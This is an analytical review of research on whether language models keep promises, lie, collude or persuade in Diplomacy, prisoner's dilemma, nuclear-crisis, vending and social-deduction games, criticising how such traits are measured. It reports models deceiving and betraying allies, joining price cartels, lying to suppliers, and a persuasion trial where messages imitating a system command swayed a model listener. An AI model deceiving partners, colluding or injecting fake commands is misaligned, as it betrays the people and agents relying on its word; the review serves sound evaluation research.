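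An earlier experiment by mostly the same team shows that models can break many promises without lying. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each model's announcements, so the models hadn't chosen what to promise. Nine models departed from their assigned announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of these choices, and for most of the models it usually found no sign that they noticed they were breaking a promise. They may have picked the action with the best payoff and ignored the announcement.

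The AI Diplomacy harness comes close to recording what such a study needs because it requires models to keep a diary. If the diary shows that Austria means to support Russia and the support never appears, the likely causes are a failed order or a very late change of mind. But the model writes the diary after negotiating, so if the entry shows that Austria will withhold its support, the model could have lied from the start or changed its mind partway through. To tell these apart, the harness would also have to ask for a plan before the first message, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* did with its human players.

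### How often people break their word

Kimi-K2 broke about half of its recorded promises. That rate is hard to judge, because good Diplomacy players are expected to break some promises and nobody has published a human rate counted the same way.

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov and colleagues, 2020) has the best data on human lies. It collected twelve games in which players marked each message they sent as true or as a lie, so there is no need to guess at intent as long as they marked their messages honestly. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) drew a test sample of 1,000 messages from the same games, and 80 of them were lies. But lies about moves made up less than 1.7% of all the messages in the games. People also lie about other things, such as what a third player told them, and comparing messages with orders would miss most of those lies.

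*More Victories, Less Cooperation* used the same method with a slightly broader definition of a lie. People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%. The paper gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other people, but it divides both by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%. So people lied to Cicero two to three times as often as to each other, rather than the six times that the paper's percentages suggest.

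People told more lies to Cicero, but they seem to have broken slightly more commitments to one another. The parser found broken commitments in 1.5% of people's messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero, though it is too inaccurate for that difference to mean much. Cicero's own rates were below 0.8%.

It is tempting to put 1.5% next to Kimi-K2's 51.2% and conclude that the model is over thirty times as treacherous as a person. But the two rates have different denominators. The first is a share of all messages, including greetings, questions and gossip, and the second is a share of promises only. They are related like this:

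broken promises per message = promises per message × broken promises per promise

People broke 98 commitments in about 7,400 messages, or 1.3%. What this implies about their betrayal rate depends entirely on how many of the messages contained a promise:

| Share of messages with a promise | Betrayal rate per promise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 2.6% | 51% |

In the last row, people are exactly as unreliable as Kimi-K2. The true share is unknown, but it could be quite low. Annotators read 8,878 pieces of text from games collected by Peskov and colleagues. Half contained no intended move, and only 598 (7%) described one completely. Some of those would have been suggestions or questions rather than promises.

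Under the harness's message limits, models also send a few long messages, each of which may contain several promises, while people in a live conversation send many short ones. A model could have a higher betrayal rate per message than a person simply because each message contains more promises. The measures differ too, since self-marked lies reflect what the sender meant, while GPT-4o's labels depend on what the orders did.

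The simplest way to get a comparable human rate is to run the same two judges on the twelve games from Peskov and colleagues, with the same four types of promise and the same check against the next orders. This would require no new human games, and the players' own marks would show how many of the promises that GPT-4o counts as broken were lies. If people broke 20% of their promises by this count, Kimi-K2 would be unusually unreliable, but if they broke 50%, it would be about as honest as a human player.

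## Claims that a model has a lasting character

Even an accurate betrayal rate describes only the games it was calculated from. Reports on the tournaments often go further and describe what kind of player a model is, calling o3 a schemer, Claude peaceful and R1 threatening. Such a description predicts how the model will play in future games, so it needs evidence from more than one setting.

### The profiles of June 2025

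The best-known profiles come from Every's public games, in which o3 drew the most attention. Firstpost reports that in one game o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was ready to "exploit German collapse". In another episode, Claude started as Gemini 2.5 Pro's ally, but o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated it and won the game. Every also describes o3 leading a coalition to stop Germany while secretly keeping Germany alive, then taking the win at the last moment.

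Claude became known as the pacifist, and Every wrote that the Claude models preferred peace "even when it meant certain defeat". R1 opened one game with the message "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", a threat that Every called unprompted, though the standard prompt that Duffy and colleagues later published tells all powers to expand aggressively. R1 came close to winning more than once. Gemini 2.5 Pro built alliances, attacked quickly and won at least one game.

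These episodes are highlights that Every picked from at least 15 games, and some of them fit the profiles badly. In the four-way draw episode, Claude left an ally for a better offer. That may not have broken a promise, but it fits poorly with the description of a model that "refused to betray anyone". A model may also have a peaceful record because it is bad at organising attacks. The news site Xataka On called the experiment a technological Rorschach test that exposed the models' training biases "and our projections", and the point about projections seems fair.

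### What a lasting trait requires

Let B(m, c) be how often model m does something, such as breaking a promise, under conditions c. The conditions include the opponents, the power, the prompt and the harness. The rate can be split into four parts:

B(m, c) = μ + a(m) + b(c) + d(m, c)

Here μ is the average over all models and conditions, and b(c) is how much conditions c shift every model up or down. The lasting trait is a(m), which is how far model m differs from the average under any conditions. The last term, d(m, c), is the remaining difference specific to model m under conditions c.

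A tournament under one set of conditions can compare models, because b(c) is the same for all of them. But it compares their values of a(m) + d(m, c), and more games under the same conditions can't separate those two terms. To separate them, researchers have to change the opponents, powers, prompts and harness, and see whether the difference between the models remains. They also need to play enough games under each set of conditions to rule out luck, and to use the same version of each model throughout.

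The small number of games weakens the 2025 profiles. Suppose Claude Opus 4 betrayed nobody in its six or so games. A model that betrays an ally in 39% of its games would still have about a 5% chance of the same record. Pooling the three Claude versions in the line-up would give 18 games and lower the betrayal rate that has this 5% chance to 15%, but pooling assumes that the three versions behave alike, which is part of the claim that needs evidence.

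Duffy and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from repeated games. Of the four models whose promises they tracked, Kimi-K2 had the most consistent betrayal rate over its eight games. The other three models' rates varied enough, even though each model always played France, that an average over eight games doesn't reliably predict the rate in the next one.

Loose naming can also make it unclear which model a claim describes. Every's line-up included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In its launch post, Every credited Opus 4 with refusing to betray anyone, but in its newsletter it credited "Claude models" in general. Firstpost calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", which is not the name of any OpenAI model. Duffy and colleagues list two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a month apart, among the models they used.

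### The same model in another country

R1's profile does not hold from one power to another, according to Every, which made the profile famous. In the newsletter that quotes R1's threat, Every also mentions the model's "habit of changing personality based on which country it played". If R1 has a lasting trait, it may be a tendency to role-play, and its threats would then depend on the role.

Assigning a model a different country in Diplomacy changes its position on the board, but the country's name alone can also affect its choices. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) describes an informal test in which a model leads a country at war. The enemy is about to kill 1,000 of that country's civilians, and the model can prevent this only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese and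 in none of 32 when they were American. Fitoussi then had it play both sides of the same confrontation, swapping only the country names. It struck in 10 of 12 trials as the United States against China, and in none of 12 as China against the United States.

Diplomacy's powers are named after real countries, so a model that seems to respond to its position could partly be responding to the word "Russia". Researchers could check this by giving France's starting position another country's name. A profile may also have to be limited to a single model, because Fitoussi found that the pattern did not recur in Claude Opus 5.5 and was weaker in Haiku 5.5, although both belong to the same generation of Claude as the model that showed it.

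### Three prompts

Duffy and colleagues measured how much of a model's style comes from its instructions, though their aim was to stop the models from wasting turns by holding their units in place. They wrote three new prompts, each more aggressive than the last, and counted Mistral-Small's orders.

| Prompt | Main message | Share of holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Minimal instructions | 58.9% |
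| First | Support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Second | Nearly every hold wastes a turn, and even a failed attack forces the enemy to defend | 40.8% |
| Third | Holding never wins; name the centres you will capture | 24.1% |

The third prompt called the units "conquistadors, not castle guards". With it, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Devstral-Small, playing France, captured nearly twice as many centres as with the baseline prompt and won nine of ten games instead of three. If the prompt made no difference, a gap in wins at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

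Mistral-Small looked passive in the baseline games and aggressive in the last set. Some of the change may be in skill rather than style, because the third prompt also included more examples of support orders, and Duffy and colleagues report that more of Mistral-Small's supports then succeeded. Someone who sees only the moves can't distinguish a change in skill from a change in style.

The first prompt could also affect a model's reputation for honesty. A model that follows it will use a unit for its own attack even after promising that unit to an ally. This could raise its betrayal rate without making it more inclined to lie.

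Models can react differently to the same prompt, and the d(m, c) term in the formula represents this difference. In Every's later games, GPT-5 gained far more from aggressive instructions than Claude Sonnet 4 did. A useful profile would therefore describe a model's behaviour under several prompts and how much that behaviour changes between them.

### Aggression scores and stronger opponents

Duffy and colleagues also tried to measure style directly. They scored the messages of four models over 20 games each, using a version of the small language model DistilBERT trained to recognise emotions in text. Kimi-K2's messages started aggressive and levelled off in the middle of the game. Qwen3's became more aggressive during the game, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small scored below 0.2 throughout. Duffy and colleagues treat this as evidence that the models have different diplomatic personalities.

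An emotion classifier reacts to tone, though, so it is a reasonable measure of how a model talks but a poor measure of how dangerous the model is to its neighbours on the board. R1's line about the burning fleet would probably get a high score even if no attack followed, and o3's friendly offer of a four-way draw would probably get a low one, even though Claude lost the game by accepting it.

A model's tone also varies with the state of the game. For every model except Mistral-Small, Duffy and colleagues found a strong link between aggressive messages and bad relations with the other powers, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.93. Relations usually get worse as a player grows, so a model that expands faster will sound angrier by 1910 than one that stays small, even if the two would write the same message in the same position. Duffy and colleagues also found that some models' tone reacts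 more strongly than others' to the same change in relations, which is better evidence of a difference in style than the raw scores are.

The best measured support for Claude's peaceful reputation comes from the relationship labels. As models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, with Claude Opus 4 the only exception. The labels don't show what orders a model gave, so Opus 4 may have attacked powers it still called friends, but the finding is at least based on more than a single memorable game.

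Kimi-K2 is the paper's main example of a model whose style changes with its opponent. Duffy and colleagues conclude that it dominates weak models and submits to strong ones. As France, it told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw its armies or face "a French boot on your throat". As Turkey, it surrendered Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, kept asking for cooperation as its position collapsed, and shared intelligence with Russia even after losing its last centre.

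That may be right, but these are two games, and more than the opponent changed between them. Kimi-K2 played a strong France in one and a threatened Turkey in the other. The printed prompts identify the players only by their powers, so Kimi-K2 would have had to work out from o3's play that it was facing a stronger model. Researchers could test this with little extra work by using the paper's method of replaying a frozen position. They could return to Turkey's position in autumn 1903 and have Devstral-Small, playing Russia, send the same demand. If Kimi-K2 still gave up Constantinople, the cause would be the position or the wording of the demand rather than the strength of the model that sent it.

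### Model families in the prisoner's dilemma

The case for lasting differences between models is stronger outside Diplomacy, in games where researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied the conditions. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

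Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, which the models knew. Most of the opponents were simple hand-written strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. The table shows how often each company's model cooperated. The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
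|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| Newer models, with a random player added in every phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Newer models, mostly against other language models | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more in all seven tournaments. If neither family had a lasting tendency to cooperate more, the chance of the same one leading in all seven would be 1 in 64. This is decent evidence that the families differ, and the difference holds across two generations of models. However, all the models were small, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

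The size of the difference is another matter, since it runs from 2.4 points to 93.5. The largest gap appears where matches are shortest, and the payoffs explain why. Suppose that the opponent cooperates until somebody defects and then never cooperates again, and let q be the chance that the match continues after each round. The two plans earn, on average,

always cooperate: 3 / (1 − q)

always defect: 5 + q / (1 − q)

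Cooperation scores at least as well as defection if q, the chance of another round, is ½ or more. In the tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, q is 0.9 or 0.75, but with a 75% chance it is 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating at 75%, where defection scores better.

Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "strategically ruthless", but one could just as well call it attentive to the payoffs and GPT-4o mini inattentive. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that Gemini took the remaining rounds into account 94% of the time and OpenAI's models 76%, which fits this reading. Gemini's friendliness in the longer matches is as real as its ruthlessness, and a model that adapts to its incentives would show both, depending on the game.

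Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament in the table. It cooperated 95.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-4o mini, but it was the most likely to cooperate again after an opponent had exploited it. The study's evidence that Claude is forgiving therefore comes from one small model under one set of conditions.

### Claude and GPT in a nuclear crisis

Seven months later, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models through a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, and anyone can compare them without a judge to interpret the messages.

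Overall, Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had signaled 72–75% of the time, compared with 50% for Gemini, but they were unreliable in different situations. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the crisis turned nuclear, 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. A single average would not show this change, and neither would a test that ended before the stakes rose.

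GPT-5.2 played differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and its escalation in those games typically peaked at 175 on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its escalation typically peaked at 900. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. He gives the models names such as "Calculating Hawk" for Claude and "Jekyll and Hyde" for GPT-5.2, but also writes that the personalities were "highly context-dependent".

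He also sees striking parallels with the prisoner's dilemma results, and these are real but loose. OpenAI's models were trusting in most of the earlier tournaments, and GPT-5.2 was passive in the open-ended crises. But GPT-4o mini cooperated most when a match was likely to end immediately, whereas GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive as a deadline approached. The end of a game evidently does not affect OpenAI's models in one consistent way.

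Descriptions of the same result have also changed. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros called Claude "the most forgiving reciprocator". Payne's 2026 paper describes that finding as Claude being "a flexible and sophisticated strategist", and *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) uses "savvy and flexible". If one researcher can describe the same result so differently, agreement between profiles from different games doesn't prove much unless someone has compared the numbers.

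### Changes between versions

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows how much a model can change from one version to the next. Vending-Bench gives a model $500 and a vending machine, and the model tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. In the arena version of the test, several models run machines at the same location.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. The two models faced different competitors, and a cartel needs a willing partner, but the refusals suggest that Opus 5.5 did not stay out for lack of one. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run, it paid $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. Neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes both its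 refusal to collude and its readiness to lie.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra never lied while running a vending business, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. Six weeks later, Astra came first in Patel's Clocktower Bench, where the evil team can hardly win without lying. Astra is evidently very good at lying when the rules assign it a liar's part, but that skill is little evidence of how inclined it is to lie in a different game.

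### Objectives or dispositions

Fixed prompts make models comparable, but a prompt may also produce the behaviour that observers then attribute to the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the models chose their own goals, and the crisis ended without war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third version, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the countries used nuclear weapons.

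League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They add that a few runs of three cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Unlike Payne's game, theirs set no goals at first and let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They don't know which of these changes mattered.

This objection applies fully to the AI Diplomacy harness, which tells every model to play for an outright win. That instruction could explain why language models in general look so warlike in these games, but it can't by itself explain why Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently under it. In the formula, an objective that all players share is part of b(c), so it drops out when one model is compared with another. League and Dawson leave open whether a difference between two models would survive a change of objective.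 Researchers could find out by running the France test with a second set of instructions that rewards a shared draw, as the rulebook does.

### Claude's reversal

The September 2026 chart, whose origin is unknown, ranked Claude models highest for lying and betrayal, which seems to be the opposite of how Every described them. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

Newer models are the most obvious possible explanation, because Anthropic released several generations of Claude in between. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show that a single release can change how a model deals with its competitors. But Opus 5.5 behaved better in the arena than Opus 5, so there is no simple trend towards treachery.

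**Another harness or prompt.** Claude Sonnet 4, which Payne calls a calculating hawk, also played in Every's games. Changing the game was therefore enough to make the same version, part of the peaceful family in Every's games, regularly go further than it had signaled. The comparison isn't perfect, because Every's strongest statements were about Opus 4. But the chart could be accurate even if the Claude models hadn't changed.

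Every published stories about Claude but no count of its broken promises. A chart of betrayals per game would show more for a model that survives longer or sends more messages, even if it keeps most of its promises. The length of the game also matters, since Claude mostly stopped lying after the first round of Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma.

A player can betray only someone who trusts it. When Claude played against o3, it was more often the victim, and weaker or more trusting neighbours would have given it more opportunities to betray.

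The most likely explanation for the apparent reversal is that the first profile was poorly supported from the start. It drew on a few selected games and grouped three versions under one name, and in its most famous episode Claude deserted an ally. The relationship labels for Opus 4 give the profile some support, but the chart is no better supported, so the contrast between the two is weak evidence that Claude changed.

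Researchers could run a simple, direct test by having Opus 4, while Anthropic still offers it, and a 2026 Claude each play France against the same six opponents, with the same prompt and the same method of counting promises. Softmax's records of broken pledges from Cogplomacy may already contain some of the data on prompts. If the same version of Claude stabs at widely different rates under different prompts, a statement about how often "Claude" betrays means very little unless it specifies the prompt.

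### Which part needs people

Games between models alone can establish that two models differ under fixed conditions. One such finding is that Kimi-K2 writes angrier messages than Gemini 2.5 Flash when both play France. To show that the difference lasts, researchers have to vary the conditions, and they can vary nearly all of them without human players.

A prediction of how a model will treat people is different, because the opponents are one of the conditions. In prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same 10% chance of the game ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time against a field of mostly hand-written strategies and 92.5% of the time against one of mostly language models. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 87.6% to 95.7%. The increases were similar, so GPT-4o mini remained the more cooperative of the two. Human opponents could raise or lower these rates, and could affect one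 model more than another. A claim that Claude will keep its word to a human ally therefore needs evidence from games in which Claude has human allies.

Researchers could answer one part of the question without human players. A model may behave differently merely because it believes it is dealing with a person. To test this, they could keep the same six model opponents and tell the tested model in half of the games that they are people. If its conduct changes, every profile from games between models depends on what the model believes about its opponents. If nothing changes, the belief alone makes no difference, but people's actual messages and moves still might.

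## Claims that a model can persuade or deceive

Persuasion depends on the opponent more directly than any other skill in Diplomacy. A player can take an undefended province whoever owns it, but a promise or a threat works only if someone acts on it. Persuading a listener means getting it to do or believe something it otherwise wouldn't, and deceiving it means getting it to believe something the speaker knows is false. A model's success rate at either therefore depends on the listener as well as the speaker, while a count of its lies describes only the speaker. When o3 talked Claude into changing sides in one of Every's games, Claude's readiness to listen mattered as much as o3's offer.

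As with playing strength, changing the listener can change how the speakers rank only if it helps some of them more than others. Researchers have to test the same speakers on different listeners to find out whether it does.

### One position with Mistral-Small as every listener

The main persuasion experiment in Diplomacy between language models kept the listener fixed. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in spring 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini took turns playing Turkey, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The prompt, which Duffy and colleagues print in an appendix, told the persuader that it still held four supply centres and had to improve its relations in this round of negotiation. (The appendix calls the persuader France, so one of the two names is presumably a slip.)

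The prompt also assigned one of six methods, and each persuader used each method in 20 trials. An attempt counted as a success if a listener changed its label for Turkey from Enemy to anything better, even Unfriendly.

Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Lying and apologizing both did much better than reasoned argument, appeals to empathy and appeals to fairness, which hardly ever worked. A message that imitated a system command succeeded 31% of the time, about as often as the best ordinary method, and moved the labels more than twice as far. The best ordinary method was probably apology, since lying succeeded too rarely.

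Success also depended on which model was persuading. GPT-4.1 mini almost never succeeded with the ordinary methods. If the 11% is an average over the three persuaders, the other two must have succeeded with about one lie in six on average.

That percentage probably counts listeners rather than trials, because no whole number of successes out of 60 rounds to 11%. With six listeners in each trial, about 40 of 360 labels would have improved. The 360 labels are far from independent tests, because every listener was the same model in the same position.

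Duffy and colleagues suggest that lies or displays of regret may move Mistral-Small more easily than reasoned argument, and they note that other models may differ. That seems fair for Mistral-Small in this position, but reasoned argument may have failed because Turkey had no good arguments. Finishing off a weak neighbour is often the right move in Diplomacy, and a listener with excellent judgement would also have turned Turkey down. To separate good judgement from stubbornness, researchers would need a position in which peace with Turkey clearly benefits the listener.

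The experiment also measured relationship labels, not orders, so a power that upgraded Turkey from Enemy to Unfriendly may still have attacked it that same turn.

### What a replay leaves out

The experiment used critical state analysis, in which Duffy and colleagues replay one frozen phase. They could run 120 replays for less than $10, compared with at least $15 for 20 full games. Replaying also removes a lot of noise, because every trial starts from the same position, so a lucky opening can't cause a difference between two methods.

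However, the trial ends before anyone can react to having been fooled. Over a whole game, the value of a lie is roughly

p × G − q × L,

where p is the chance that the listener believes it, G is what the liar gains if so, q is the chance that someone finds out, and L is what the liar then loses through retaliation and lost trust. The replay estimates only p. In Diplomacy q is close to 1 for any lie about moves, because all the orders become public at the end of the turn. A method with a high p can therefore still be a bad way to play.

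In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, describes a good example from its games with people. Meta had built Cicero to send messages that matched its plans. When it planned something that a partner would dislike, its filters rejected the honest messages as bad strategy, and it sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the partner's message in time. Human players tend to write this after a silence, so Cicero had probably picked up the excuse from its training data. Partners often accepted it and went on cooperating, with Cicero now in a better position. But the excuse worked less well when Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

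Each replay of the turn with the apology would have counted as a success. Apology was probably also the best ordinary method on Mistral-Small, so its success rate there may well overstate how well it would work over a whole game.

People also become harder to deceive with practice, according to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Compliance with a deceptive model fell over successive questions, while compliance with a truthful one held steady. People who had already resisted a deceptive model complied much less afterwards. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall in this way.

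Researchers could capture some of these effects by running each replay for three more game years. This would add six movement turns and cost perhaps seven times as much, but still less than a tenth as much as a full game.

### Cicero's messages and its human listeners

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* measured persuasion by the orders players gave. Across 24 games, people filled 69 of the 168 seats, with two to four people in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The human players came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and knew they would face a bot. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

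People marked their own lies and also marked every message they received as true or a lie. Before negotiation began, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves. People entered theirs, and for Cicero the researchers logged the planned moves it used to generate its messages. The parser used to find broken commitments also identified suggested moves, so that software could compare them with the listener's orders.

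Player i persuades player j if i suggests a move that j had not planned and j then orders it. In symbols, if a is the suggested move, persuasion requires that

a is in j's final orders, and a is not in j's initial plan.

The software detected persuasion more accurately than broken commitments. Of the cases it flagged, 81% were real, and it found 72% of all real cases. This is accurate enough to compare groups, though a listener may sometimes have changed its plan for reasons unrelated to the message.

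Both people and Cicero made suggestions of this kind in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often the listener adopted them.

| Speaker | Human listener | Cicero as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when the listener was human. Judging by the message counts, people tried to persuade other people roughly 180 times and Cicero tried to persuade people roughly 560 times, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. When Cicero was the listener, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be luck. Duffy and colleagues used Mistral-Small as their only listener, and a study that used Cicero the same way would have missed most of the human advantage.

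Cicero may have been less persuasive partly because people knew that a bot was playing. They became quite good at spotting it during a game, and they marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. Cicero also dates from 2022 and its language model is small by current standards, so these rates are a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do.

### Winning without persuading

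Cicero was less persuasive than the human players but stronger at the game. It won 20 of the 24 games, while its 59% share of the seats would have given it about 14. When Cicero played Austria, it finished with 7.9 supply centres on average, compared with 1.0 for people playing Austria.

Another experiment tested directly how much Cicero's messages contributed. It consisted of 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent normal messages in a third of the games, only messages about moves in another third, and random messages from old games in the rest. The best type of message was worth 0.2 supply centres more than the random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 more.

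The result from those 180 games shows that a player can win full-press games without gaining much from its messages. But all the listeners were copies of Cicero, which even people could rarely persuade, so the result doesn't show that messages are nearly useless in Diplomacy. They probably helped more in the games with people. A model's win rate in full-press games is evidence of persuasive skill only if the same model does worse against the same opponents when it can't send messages.

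Well-written messages don't show that negotiating improves a model's results. In SPIN-Bench, Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge the messages that players sent. It judged that every model's messages matched its stated aims at least 98% of the time, and that the models mostly proposed deals that were good for both sides. Yet one of those models, o1, finished with fewer centres when it could negotiate than when it could not.

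### The same persuader with different listeners

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have put a current language model in a live full-press Diplomacy game with people. The closest equivalent is a persuasion game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), where o3 and human persuaders tried to persuade both a machine and people.

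The persuader wants the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about what the proposals would do, and the target doesn't know four of them. If the persuader reveals nothing, or everything, the target will prefer a different proposal. To succeed, the persuader has to reveal the right two facts and withhold the rest. In some games the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in others it has to find out by asking.

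Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target, each in a separate experiment. In the first, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned values, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In the second, people played the same part with assigned values, and in the third, people followed their own views.

| Target | o3, target's views hidden | People, target's views hidden | o3, target's views shown | People, target's views shown |
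|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the target's views were hidden, o3 did no better against the program than random disclosure would have, and far worse than the human persuaders. Against people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders. Its lead there could be due to chance, but its improvement relative to them is much too large to be. A researcher who had tested o3 only on the program would have concluded that it can't persuade anyone whose views it doesn't already know.

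Moore and colleagues then worked out what the program would have chosen if it had received the messages that o3 sent to people with assigned values. When views were hidden, those messages persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Because the messages were the same, the difference came entirely from who received them.

Given what they had learned, the people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have, so they weren't simply gullible. But they volunteered information, and they were willing to pick the persuader's proposal when it left them no worse off, whereas the program kept its original choice whenever two options looked equally good. Much of what counted as persuasion was therefore cooperation, as it often is in Diplomacy.

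In this experiment, then, success with a machine did not predict success with people. The program was much stricter than a chat model, and Mistral-Small may respond more like a person, but there is some evidence against relying on that. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models' judgments of replies on an online forum with those of the forum's users, who confirm whether a reply changed their view. Agreement was slight, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

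Recorded human games also fit poorly with the results from Mistral-Small. Li and colleagues found that players who used more reasoning in their messages tended to gain more supply centres that year, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation for apologies was the same. These correlations don't establish that the messages caused the gains, since a player who is doing well may simply write more. But they don't show the wide gap between apology and argument that Duffy and colleagues found.

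o3's results also don't establish that models in general are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the existing studies and found no consistent difference between the two. The results varied a great deal from study to study, probably because they depended on the setting.

Researchers could test fairly quickly whether Duffy and colleagues' ranking of methods holds for people. They could show the frozen position and Turkey's messages to human Diplomacy players and ask each for a new label and a set of orders. At ten minutes each, 120 players would take 20 hours, so testing one persuader with the five ordinary methods would take about 100 hours, a quarter of the time Cicero's league games took.

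### Whether anyone was fooled

Researchers can say that a model deceives well only if they know how often listeners believe its lies and how often they believe a person's. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, the human players told one another 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients marked only five of them as lies. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages they received from other people, and marking that many at random would have caught about three of the lies. A model whose lies go undetected by human players nine times out of ten would therefore be no better at lying than an ordinary player.

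*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) concludes that language models deceive better than people in the party game Mafia, where a secret minority tries to avoid discovery. Models played 35 games, and another model then read the transcripts and tried to identify the mafia. It did worse on these transcripts than on those of human games. But because the detector was a language model, it may have been poor at noticing signs of deception that a person would catch. The honest players were also models in one set of games and people in the other. If models all write in much the same way, the liars among them will be harder to pick out even if they lie no better than people. Asking people to read both sets of transcripts would address the first problem but not the second.

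GPT-6 Astra's successful lies in the Clocktower Bench that Patel ran also fooled only teams of other models. They show that Astra can build a false story that Claude Opus 5.5 accepts, a skill that matters wherever models deal with one another. We don't know how a group of experienced human players would respond to the same story.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) put people and models in the same live games of Avalon, a hidden-role game in which a few evil players try to sabotage a larger good team. Each game had three people and three model agents. Two games ran side by side so that six people were always in the room, which made it harder to guess that some players were programs, although a few participants noticed. All the models were on the good side, and only people played the evil roles, so the games could show how well models detect human deception,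 but the models never had to deceive a person.
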